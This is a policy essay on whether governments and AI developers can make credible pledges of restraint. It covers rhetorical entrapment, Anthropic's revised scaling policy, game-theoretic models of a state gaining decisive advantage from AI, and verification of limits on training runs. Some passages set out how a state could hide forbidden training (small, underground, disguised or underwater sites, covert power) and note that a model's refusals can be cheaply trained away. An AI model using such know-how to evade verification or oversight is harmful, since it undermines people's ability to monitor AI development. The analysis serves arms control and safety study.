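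The member states gave way in small steps. In June 1992 the Commission wrote a report that treated accession almost as an agreed goal, and the member states attached it to their summit conclusions with little discussion. A year later, in Copenhagen, they agreed that the associated countries "shall become members". Negotiations with five of them began in March 1998, and eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

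Small steps can lead a government to an outcome it would have refused at the outset, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose enlargement would leave a member 10 units worse off. Refusing in public would leave it 3 units worse off through embarrassment at first, and 3 more for every statement of support it had already signed. Refusing would leave the chance of enlargement unchanged.

| Step | Chance of enlargement if it signs | Added expected cost of signing | Cost of refusing |
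|---|---|---|---|
| Vague statement of principle | 20% | 2 | 3 |
| Formal promise | 50% | 3 | 6 |
| Opening of negotiations | 100% | 5 | 9 |

The government signs each time because it would lose more by refusing, and it loses 10 in all. Had it looked ahead, it would have refused at the start and lost 3. Schimmelfennig thinks the reluctant members signed partly because they expected it to be a long time before they had to honor the early commitments. Governments that know this history have a good reason to keep their first statement vague. If one of them signs a precise statement anyway, its rival can infer that the signer doesn't greatly fear where the statement may lead.

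### What entrapment requires

Argument could constrain the governments Schimmelfennig studied even if they were insincere, provided they belonged to a community, cared about their standing in it, and had endorsed its standard before it became burdensome. The standard also had to be clear and consistent enough that they could not easily explain it away, and someone credible had to be willing to point out the mismatch between their words and their conduct.

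His evidence consists largely of speeches and official documents, and the main sign of entrapment is silence, which is hard to interpret. He concedes that he has no direct evidence that governments changed their positions because they worried about their credibility. The closest evidence is in the memoirs of Mitterrand's adviser Hubert Védrine, which say the president felt morally awkward about resisting. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, each endorsing that country's hopes of membership, and Hungary's prime minister promptly announced his confidence in "the French President's word".

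Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, in "Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms" (2007), set motives aside. They reason that researchers can hardly ever prove that an argument changed someone's mind, but can examine what replies were open to the opponent. An opponent can dispute the terms of a debate, or accept them and dispute what follows. Krebs and Jackson call an argument coercive when it leaves the opponent with no reply that the public would accept.

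Their example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking religious minority whose men Israel has conscripted since 1956. Druze activists argued that people who share the burden of defending the country deserve equal rights. Israeli leaders had long treated military service as a mark of full citizenship, so they found this hard to answer and made concessions. Most Muslim and Christian Arabs in Israel did not serve and could not use the argument. The comparison is helpful because both groups faced the same state, but Israel also had other reasons to reward the Druze, who had been useful allies. The argument also had limits. In 2018 Israel passed a law defining itself as the nation-state of the Jewish people, without mentioning equality. Tens of thousands joined a protest led by Druze, but the government left the law as it was.

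Margarita Petrova's "Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement" (2016) concerns weapons, so its case is closer to a restraint pledge. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Britain had used them in Kosovo and Iraq and at first resisted a general ban. It accepted that the unreliable kinds should be given up, but defended the M85, a newer bomblet, because it was designed to destroy itself if it failed to explode. Israel fired M85s into Lebanon in 2006, and specialists who examined the ground afterwards found far more duds than tests had suggested.

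The British government had based its case on reliability and now had few arguments left. In May 2008, during the final negotiations in Dublin, Prime Minister Gordon Brown agreed to give up all of Britain's cluster munitions. Petrova reconstructs the change from the public debate and participants' accounts. The "enticement" in her title refers to the credit ministers could expect for leading the campaign they had obstructed, so embarrassment was only part of the pressure on them.

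### Objections from power and interest

Britain is a middling power with allies to please, but a stronger state may reinterpret its words. In February 2022 the White House press secretary said that Russia's reported use of cluster munitions in Ukraine could be a war crime. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send cluster munitions to Ukraine. When critics immediately pointed out the contradiction, the administration replied that its shells left far fewer duds than Russia's and that Ukraine would fire them on its own territory. Völkerrechtsblog's *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (2023) points out that the United States, Russia and Ukraine had not joined the convention banning these weapons, which 111 countries had ratified, and that some of the criticism was indirect. Many of the governments best placed to shame Washington also wanted Ukraine to win.

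The political scientist Adam Bower describes a contrary case. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that the United States would adopt almost all of the global ban on antipersonnel mines, despite longstanding military and political opposition. Bower traces American policy over 25 years and argues that campaigners and domestic politicians drew officials into a continuing debate about the harm mines do to civilians. Successive administrations tried to soften the criticism by gradually conceding to the critics' framing of the issue. Weaker states can also build up a standard without the great powers. Petrova's *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (2019) describes how the bans on landmines and cluster munitions spread quickly even though the United States, Russia and China opposed them.

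But the American concession on mines did not last. Obama's policy made an exception for Korea from the start. President Trump canceled the policy in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024, days after the Lima meeting, Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 five European members of the mine ban treaty, all near Russia, gave notice that they were leaving. Arguments about civilian harm had persuaded these governments when they had little military need for mines, but had much less influence once they feared a war.

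This makes it hard to tell entrapment from ordinary self-interest. Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova argued in 2003 that enlargement offered existing EU members large long-run gains at modest cost. The newcomers had to accept farm payments that started at a quarter of the western level, so the reluctant members avoided some of the losses they had feared. Schimmelfennig's best answer concerns timing. The balance of power had not changed since 1991, and negotiations opened before the members had settled the reforms that would determine who paid.

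Ukraine's application to the EU is inconclusive evidence. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement* describes how President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who applied five days after the Russian invasion began, met each obstacle with appeals to the EU's own rules and values. In December 2023 the EU's leaders agreed to open negotiations after Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, who opposed the decision, left the room so that the others could take it. Schimmelfennig's theory would predict this acquiescence. But the invasion had also given the other members a strong security reason to want Ukraine in the EU, and Leuffen (2024) introduced a scholarly debate on whether the theory still explains enlargement under these conditions. Britain's reversal on the M85 is better evidence, because the Ministry of Defence had argued for keeping the weapon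 and nothing about Britain's enemies had changed. However, giving up the M85 was a fairly small loss.

### Whose words could bind Washington and Beijing

Human control is the standard for AI that governments voice most widely. Biden and Xi endorsed it for nuclear weapons at Lima, and Xi has called for it in AI generally. Both countries also signed the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit in Britain in November 2023, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Neither government has endorsed a limit on training, so nobody can quote one back to them. The table shows how much the existing statements would help a critic.

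| Conduct | Words a critic could quote | Reply open to the government |
|---|---|---|
| A machine launches a nuclear weapon on its own | The Lima statement | None that leaves the statement with any meaning |
| Software recommends a launch and an officer approves it within a minute | The Lima statement | A human made the decision |
| A company trains a model that it may be unable to control | Xi's call for human control, or the Bletchley Declaration | The model is under control, and the rival is training one too |

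In Krebs and Jackson's framework, a loose standard lets a government accept the terms of the debate and then win the argument about what follows from them. Governments seem to choose their words with this in mind. In September 2024 China declined to endorse a document from a military AI summit in Seoul that called for human involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons. Two months later Xi accepted the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision itself.

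Anyone quoting these words also needs credibility. Washington and Beijing can quote each other, but each can dismiss the other as a competitor seeking an advantage, much as reluctant Europeans dismissed Thatcher. A country with no frontier AI industry, such as Austria, would be harder to dismiss on those grounds. Austria helped lead the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions and hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in 2024. Allies that endorsed the 2023 American declaration on responsible military use of AI could quote it to Washington, and members of the World AI Cooperation Organization could quote Xi to Beijing.

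China may be an easier target than President Trump's government, which makes few claims to restraint that critics could quote. China presents its new organization as a service to developing countries and describes AI under human control as a principle for everyone, so it would struggle to refuse a request to define "human control". Critics could ask first for a definition, then for a rule on how long an officer must have to question a machine's advice, and then for a description of how China applies the rule. Enlargement advanced in roughly this way.

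The larger obstacle is that Washington and Beijing don't belong to a community like the EU. European ministers met constantly, needed each other's votes and drew part of their legitimacy from the standard at issue. Nothing comparable would make an American or Chinese official feel awkward about refusing.

### A company that rewrote its own standard

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is an example of an AI developer whose critics could quote it precisely. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published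 a third version without that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favored competitiveness. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required for more capable models. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and a board member said that the company preferred flexibility to tying itself to the mast.

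Entrapment relies on the kind of criticism Anthropic received. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote had always let the company relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. They fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the pause was binding. They also came to prefer an open change to a promise the company would not have kept, although they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

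Exposure did not make Anthropic restore the pledge. The company answered that a pause by one developer would hand the lead to less careful ones, an argument many of its critics partly accepted. It moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the safeguards already in place and promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a published set of goals it described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

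This case mainly shows how easily a rival's conduct can serve as a reason for dropping restraint, and either government could use the same reason against the other. It is weaker evidence about whether governments can resist such arguments, because a company faces pressures that a state does not. Anthropic could not stop its American competitors, but Washington could order all of them to pause at once, so it would need an excuse only about foreign ones. Anthropic also wrote its standard alone and could change it alone, as it did three more times by 26 May, whereas no member of the European Community could rewrite the founding treaty by itself. A pledge that a government publishes on its own is more like Anthropic's policy. The Lima sentence falls somewhere in between, because either government could abandon it at any time but the other would still have the text on its website.

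## Pledges by a state that may gain overwhelming power from AI

Critics can embarrass a government with its own words only while it cares what they think. A government with a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to impose its will on rivals without fear of retaliation, might stop caring. Before a government gains this advantage, while its rivals can still attack to stop it, they have to decide whether to believe its pledge not to subjugate them.

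President Harry Truman made a promise of this kind in October 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, calling the bomb a "sacred trust" that America would not violate. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a Soviet bomb two months earlier, and he did not slow it. America did not use its monopoly to conquer anyone, so the promise was sincere enough, but it doesn't seem to have reassured Moscow.

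### The game

Patell and Guest turn Fearon's 1997 model of threats into a model of restraint. In their game, a leading state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, and a rival fears what it will do. The game has three steps:

1. Chance makes the leader restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader then makes a pledge, or stays silent. Breaking the pledge carries a penalty, m.
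2. The rival hears the pledge and decides whether to attack. A war costs each side c and ends the game before the leader gains its advantage.
3. If the rival has not attacked, the leader gains the advantage and either dominates the rival or leaves it alone.

An aggressive leader gains V from domination, and a restrained one gains nothing. The table uses illustrative values of c = 10, V = 50, and a loss of 25 for a rival that the leader dominates.

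| Outcome | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −10 | −10 |
| The leader leaves the rival alone | 0 | 0 |
| An aggressive leader dominates the rival | 50 − m | −25 |
| A restrained leader dominates the rival | −m | −25 |

The rival does better to attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 40%, since 40% of 25 is 10. This is the same threshold as in the first chapter, where the rival waited if it was at least 60% sure of restraint.

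### A penalty that binds both types

The game is easiest to solve backwards. Let m be 65. An aggressive leader that has pledged and then gains its advantage gets 50 − 65 = −15 by dominating the rival and 0 by leaving it alone, so it keeps its word. The rival can work this out, so it does not attack a leader that has pledged. At the start, both types of leader expect 0 if they pledge and −10 if they stay silent and the rival attacks, so both pledge and both keep their word.

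Patell and Guest prove that this outcome is possible if and only if the penalty m is at least as large as V, as in the first chapter's example of a binding pledge. If the penalty were smaller, the rival would expect an aggressive leader to pledge and then cheat, so it would decide based on its prior belief, as it would without a pledge.

The result also requires the rival to attack a leader that stays silent. A rival that starts out 50% sure of restraint will attack. One that starts out 70% sure expects to lose only 7.5 by waiting, so it will attack only if it takes silence as a sign of aggression. If it doesn't, an aggressive leader can stay silent and still get its 50. A trusting rival is therefore in a weak position to demand a binding pledge.

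### Why the aggressive leader imitates the restrained one

In a separating equilibrium, only a restrained leader would pledge. The rival would then trust any leader that pledged and attack any that did not. But an aggressive leader could avoid the attack by pledging too, and its payoff would be at least 0 because it could always keep the pledge. No penalty for breaking the pledge is large enough to prevent this, since a leader that keeps it never suffers the penalty.

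Patell and Guest find an exception if an aggressive leader also loses something, r, by leaving its advantage unused. The leader may fear that its rival will build its own powerful AI and erase the lead. The table shows an aggressive leader's options when the penalty is 65.

| Cost of leaving the advantage unused (r) | Stays silent, and the rival attacks | Pledges, then dominates | Pledges and complies |
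|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −15 | **0** |
| 5 | −10 | −15 | **−5** |
| 12 | **−10** | −15 | −12 |

In the bottom row, an aggressive leader prefers war now to either way of pledging. Only a restrained leader pledges, so the pledge reveals the leader's type. In general, this requires r ≥ c and m ≥ V + c, where V + c is 60 here.

Separation leads to war whenever the leader is aggressive, as the bottom row shows, while nobody fights in the top two rows. A leader's fear of being overtaken also makes a binding pledge harder to sustain. With r at 5, the penalty has to be at least 55 to make an aggressive leader keep its word, because it now loses something by complying too. Separation is probably the less realistic case, since it is hard to imagine a government that would rather suffer an attack than make a promise.

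Sunk costs do worse, because an aggressive leader gains more from being trusted. A restrained leader gains 10 by convincing the rival (0 instead of −10), and an aggressive one gains 60 (50 instead of −10). Both would pay up to 10, but only the aggressive leader would pay more, so a very large sunk cost would, if anything, be a reason for alarm. Adding a cost for leaving the advantage unused doesn't help, because money already spent does not make domination less attractive. Installment costs fail in the same way. Reducible costs can work because the leader gets them back only by complying.

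### Penalties that shrink and intentions that change

The model assumes that a penalty of 65 exists. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary politics could impose one, and call this the *power shift* problem. The leader makes its pledge now but would be tempted to break it once it is far more powerful. If AI raised the value of domination from 50 to 100, an aggressive leader would gain a net 35 by breaking the same pledge.

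The penalty may also shrink as the temptation grows, because a dominant state has little need for a good reputation abroad and voters at home may welcome the breach. A sum of money that seems enormous now could be trivial after an AI-driven economic boom. Patell and Guest think that some penalty would remain, because a country that could outgrow its rivals might prefer prosperity and goodwill to ruling as a tyrant. But they don't think this alone would make a pledge credible.

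The *type shift* problem is that a restrained leadership may become aggressive, because an election replaces it or because power changes its outlook. If the leadership turns aggressive with probability p before it gains the advantage, and then breaks its pledge, the rival should wait only if p is at most c divided by the rival's loss from domination, which is 10/25, or 40%, in the example. If the chance of turning aggressive is 10% each year and the change is permanent, p exceeds 40% in the fifth year. The rival may also assume the worst, because no official has ever held this much power and there is no record to judge by.

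This calculation assumes that the newly aggressive government would break its word. If the penalty were still larger than the gain, it would comply, and its new aims would not matter. So changing intentions and a penalty that is too small are dangerous mainly in combination. Regular diplomacy can help with changing intentions, because officials who keep meeting can renew their assurances and notice when the other side's aims have changed, but it does not make the penalty larger.

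### Why partial reassurance may be enough

The argument so far assumes that the rival is certain the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think a real rival would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would want to use it to destroy a rival's sovereignty. The risk of domination is the product of these three probabilities. In the example, a rival that puts them at 80%, 75% and 80% sees a 48% risk and attacks. If American assurances lower the last figure to 60%, the risk falls to 36% and the rival waits, although it still thinks Washington would probably abuse the advantage.

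The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the assurances need to hold only until it does.

How reassuring this is depends on how bad subjugation is compared with war. If subjugation were ten times as bad as a preventive war, instead of two and a half times, the rival would tolerate only a 10% risk of it, and assurances would have to bring that last figure below 17%. But attacking a nuclear power could easily be worse than subjugation.

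Assurances can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons are on the way. If a rival saw only a 50% chance that a decisive advantage was possible, and the other two chances were as before, it would see a 30% risk and wait. If an elaborate American pledge raised that 50% to 80% while cutting the chance of abuse to 60%, the risk would rise to 36%.

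The political scientist Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, therefore advises the country in the lead not to oversell what AI can do. The second Trump administration has done the opposite, asserting in its National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power". AI companies also have good reason to impress their investors, and Mueller thinks they influence perceptions more than the government does.

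### Escrow, model specifications and foreclosure

Patell and Guest look for penalties that would still work after a shift in power. *Escrow* works like the deposit with a neutral bank described in an earlier chapter. One difficulty is that an aggressive leader could wait for the last repayment and then strike. They suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could house a large number of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so the host would never need to return them. The host could seize or destroy them after a breach.

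The deposit would still have to be worth as much to the state as domination when it was tempted to dominate, and chips abroad would matter less to a country that had built many more at home. Patell and Guest also mention depositing prized historical artifacts, which would not become more plentiful. An aggressive leading state could also take the deposit back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips. The host would also need the courage to punish the most powerful state in the world on someone else's behalf.

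A *model specification* sets out how a developer wants its AI system to behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American systems. A government could add a public procedure for changing the specifications, so that removing this principle would give rivals some warning, as repealing a law does. But developers can't reliably make a system follow its specification, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. The measure is therefore a modest signal, and it makes it slightly harder for an official to misuse the system.

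The same is true of limits on presidential power. Patell and Guest favor requiring consultation with Congress before a first strike, but they point out that the details could defeat the purpose. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Terms like these might not cover an attack by AI-derived weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

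A *foreclosure guarantee* would go further by making domination impossible, or nearly so. The leader would build only AI systems that lacked the dangerous abilities or reliably refused to use them. If the rival could be sure of this, it would not need to care about the leader's intentions at all. Patell and Guest see several obstacles besides the difficulty of steering AI:

- The rival would have to know that the leader had no other, secret systems.
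- A system that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons.
- A system could help to build a successor without the same limits. Preventing that might require AI that resists changes to its own goals, which would make accidents harder to correct and would let someone lock in bad principles as easily as good ones.

A state could also build limits into its weapons. Patell and Guest discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's idea of *active shields*, which can fire only in response to aggression. Such a weapon would need some way to recognize an attack, and its owner could try to fake one. Each government would also bargain for criteria that it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler rule would be for a missile to disable itself on entering the rival's airspace. That condition is harder to fake, but the missile would also be useless for retaliation,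 so no country would want the rule on most of its arsenal.

Their last mechanism is a kill switch that would automatically lock or destroy the leader's own assets, such as the power supply of its military data centers, if it struck first. They compare this with the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognize the result. A kill switch would not need other governments to cooperate, but a false alarm could cripple a country that had not attacked. Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today.

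### Whether a decisive advantage is possible

Nuclear retaliation might already be a large enough penalty. If an aggressive leader saw a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to retaliation, its expected loss from domination would be 100 and its gain would be 50, so it would leave its rival alone even without a pledge. This argument depends on whether AI could remove the threat of retaliation.

Fearon himself thinks this unlikely. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, so even a very intelligent machine could not reliably estimate the odds. A threatened state could also add decoys, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance,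 which even a perfect missile defense would not stop.

In the interview summarized in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers point out that even a 95% effective nuclear first strike would leave the attacker open to unacceptable damage. China has roughly 600 warheads, so about 30 would survive such a strike.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues the opposite on economic grounds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a state can always overwhelm its enemy's defenses by building more missiles. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of about ten, mainly by automating engineering and paperwork. Suppose the AI leader's interceptors fell to $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million.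 If the rival spent $1 billion on 1,000 extra missiles, the leader could counter them for $100 million instead of $10 billion. The leader could also afford enough radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines and mobile launchers.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a similar danger but does not predict it. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, a century of progress would take place by 2040, well within the life of the submarines navies are now building.

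Pimpale shows that the price of a first strike could fall, but doesn't answer Fearon's point that nobody could rehearse one, and says little about smuggled bombs. Pimpale also counts one interceptor per missile. The leader would need many, because interceptors in orbit circle the Earth and only a small fraction would be in range of a given launch site at any moment. A fully reliable first strike therefore still looks out of reach, but a rival that saw the satellites and interceptors being launched could reasonably be frightened before anyone knew whether they worked.

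This suggests a narrower pledge not to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats that as the most important part of an assurance about sovereignty. It would also preserve other states' ability to punish a breach, which makes wider promises believable. Mueller adds that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could inflict enough harm to deter misconduct. The pledge would cover interceptors, satellites and drones, which are easier to count than intentions are to judge.

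Pimpale doubts that a leading state would agree to limit these systems by treaty, because only the laggard would gain. In Patell and Guest's model, the leader has a reason to agree because it wants to avoid a preventive war. Pimpale himself lists sabotage of training runs and attacks on data centers among a laggard's options. A leader would have something to gain from restraint only if it took these threats seriously.

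### Reassurance from both sides

Some analysts want to make that threat explicit. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same argument, and predicts that the United States would consider cyberattacks on Chinese data centers if China were about to win. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might try to keep China from building human-level AI.

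Others would reduce the fear without relying on a promise. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for "restraint", meaning fewer military commitments abroad and more investment at home. They think a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it were large enough to threaten the security of the United States itself. A country that behaved this way for years might seem less dangerous, and its conduct would be harder to fake than a speech. But they also want AI to replace soldiers without any loss of combat power, which would not reassure Beijing much, and they note that the Trump administration's overseas raids and threats to seize land are inconsistent with restraint.

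In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new weapons, whoever leads the race. A country that could survive falling behind would have less reason to attack, and so less need to believe its rival's promises.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (RAND, February 2026), agrees about resilience but would add a pledge from each side not to attack the other's AI programs. He thinks the threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of targets without using nuclear weapons, and neither could tell when to strike. He also expects AI to advance unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single breakthrough would give one state complete control. He accepts that trust is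 too low for promises to solve the problem, but sees them as a base for further measures.

A promise not to attack should be easier to enforce than a promise not to dominate, because the victim of an attack can still hit back. The penalty for breaking it might not need to be large either. The rival that saw a 48% risk of domination expected to lose 12 by waiting and 10 by attacking, so any penalty above 2 would have deterred it.

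However, the rival's threat to attack also makes an aggressive leader willing to bind itself. If the rival gave up that threat unconditionally, such a leader could refuse to make any pledge, gain its advantage and take the 50. The rival would do better to make its promise not to attack conditional on the leader keeping its own pledge and leaving the rival's nuclear deterrent intact.

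## What a rival can observe: hidden breaches of AI pledges

A rival that promises not to attack as long as the leading state keeps its pledge needs some way to tell whether the leader has kept it. The voters, allies and neutral bankers in earlier chapters also can't punish a breach they don't know about. Let m be the penalty for a breach, g the gain from it, and q the chance that the people who would impose the penalty find out. A pledge deters cheating only if q × m is greater than g.

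Suppose the penalty for an exposed breach is 100 and the gain from cheating is 20. If the chance of exposure is 30%, the expected penalty is 30 and the state keeps its word. If the chance is 10%, the expected penalty is 10 and the state cheats. The tipping point is 20%. A harsher penalty can make up for a lower chance of exposure, but it has to be more than 200 when that chance is 10% and more than 2,000 when it is 1%.

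The longer a breach lasts, the more likely others are to notice it. If the chance of exposure is 10% each year, it is 19% over two years and 27% over three, so the penalty in the example deters a three-year project but not a two-year one. Three independent ways of detecting a breach, each with a 10% chance of success, would also give a 27% chance of exposure in a single year.

The state acts on its own estimate of q. An intelligence agency that can detect 40% of breaches but hides this ability to protect its sources won't deter a state that puts the figure at 10%. The agency may also learn of a breach and say nothing for the same reason. Its own government can then respond, but voters and other states can't.

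### What each pledge leaves outsiders to see

| Pledge | What a breach would leave to see | When others would probably see it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear launches | Changes to software and procedure | After a launch, if at all |
| Limit on training runs | Chips, buildings, power use and staff | During construction or training, if the site is large |
| No subjugation of rivals | Open domination | When it may be too late to punish |

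The human control that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima depends on software and procedures in some of the most secret buildings in either country. Even an inspector inside one of them might learn little. Human control can mean approving each important action a system takes, or only watching and stepping in when necessary. Breaking Defense (2026) notes far more agreement on the need for human control than on how to achieve it. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the American think tank IAPS, adds that a person can formally authorize an attack after a system has already shaped how they see the decision.

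Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches because the computer handles the takeoff more reliably. The pilot is responsible for the aircraft but isn't flying it. A rival watching an officer at a nuclear console could not easily tell whether the officer was likewise responsible for a decision that a computer was making.

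The non-subjugation pledge has the opposite problem. A government could not hide that it had subjugated its rivals, so q is close to 1. But m could be close to 0 by then, because of the power shift that Patell and Guest describe.

### Finding a forbidden training run

The training pledge is the easiest of the three to check, at least for large runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center must be for outsiders to miss it, measuring size in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip.

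| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since the site fits in a 12-meter container |

One program that searches satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, and large training runs take much longer at small sites. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's order on AI, takes a month on 100,000 chips, almost ten months on 10,000, and eight years on 1,000. A state that trains at a site too small to notice therefore gives its rivals much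 longer to catch it by other means.

This advantage may not last. Better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing power, so a limit would have to fall over time to cover the same risks. Developers are also learning to spread a single run over several sites.

Deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. A state might also generate the electricity for such a site covertly. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

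A state could also try to hide its chips under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Fixing such faults often means unplugging a connector or cleaning a cable by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. The builders would also need shipyards that make pressure hulls and some of the world's 20 to 30 ships that can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to hide a data center underground or disguise it as a factory.

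A government might not need a secret site, because satellites can show that a data center exists but not what its chips are computing, and a forbidden run could take place among permitted work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to check the chips, such as security features inside them, devices that read the traffic between them, and sensors that measure their power use. They expect that a determined state could get around these checks until there is substantial technical progress. But whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work could begin almost immediately.

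Outsiders could also compare every published model with the training runs a government had declared and verified, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests. This comparison would expose a company that sold a forbidden model, but not an army that kept one for itself.

A promise to stop research would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to come up with about half of the new techniques behind two leading models. No known method could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would have to run larger, more visible experiments to test them properly.

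### Showing that nothing is hidden

A government that keeps its AI pledge has to convince its rival that it has no secret program, which is harder than showing what its known data centers do. Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons by the mid-1990s, but Saddam Hussein never convinced the United States of this, partly because he wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had them. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles.

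Counting chips helps a rival find hidden sites because very few companies can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's source, researchers could identify the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had produced. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only have to search for the old ones, which become less useful each year.

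A government could also promise not to hide anything. Arms control treaties from the 1970s onwards barred the United States and the Soviet Union from interfering with each other's satellites and other means of surveillance. If a state made a similar promise along with its training pledge, a camouflaged data center would itself be a breach, whatever its chips were used for. Inspections would go further, but governments have been reluctant to demand them even when a treaty gives them the right. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but, as Scher points out, none has ever done so.

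### Unequal openness

Satellites can photograph Inner Mongolia as easily as Texas, but the other sources of evidence vary widely between countries. Since November 2025 the research group Epoch AI has published a map of large AI data centers, based on satellite images, company statements and permits. It started with 13 American sites, with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46%, though *Methodology* gives a range of 30% to 79%.

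Most of the mapped sites are in the United States, where a company that installs diesel generators must usually apply for an air quality permit. The permit may list the number of generators and their power, and sometimes includes blueprints. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, counts only three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Large Chinese sites can still be observed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that one in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

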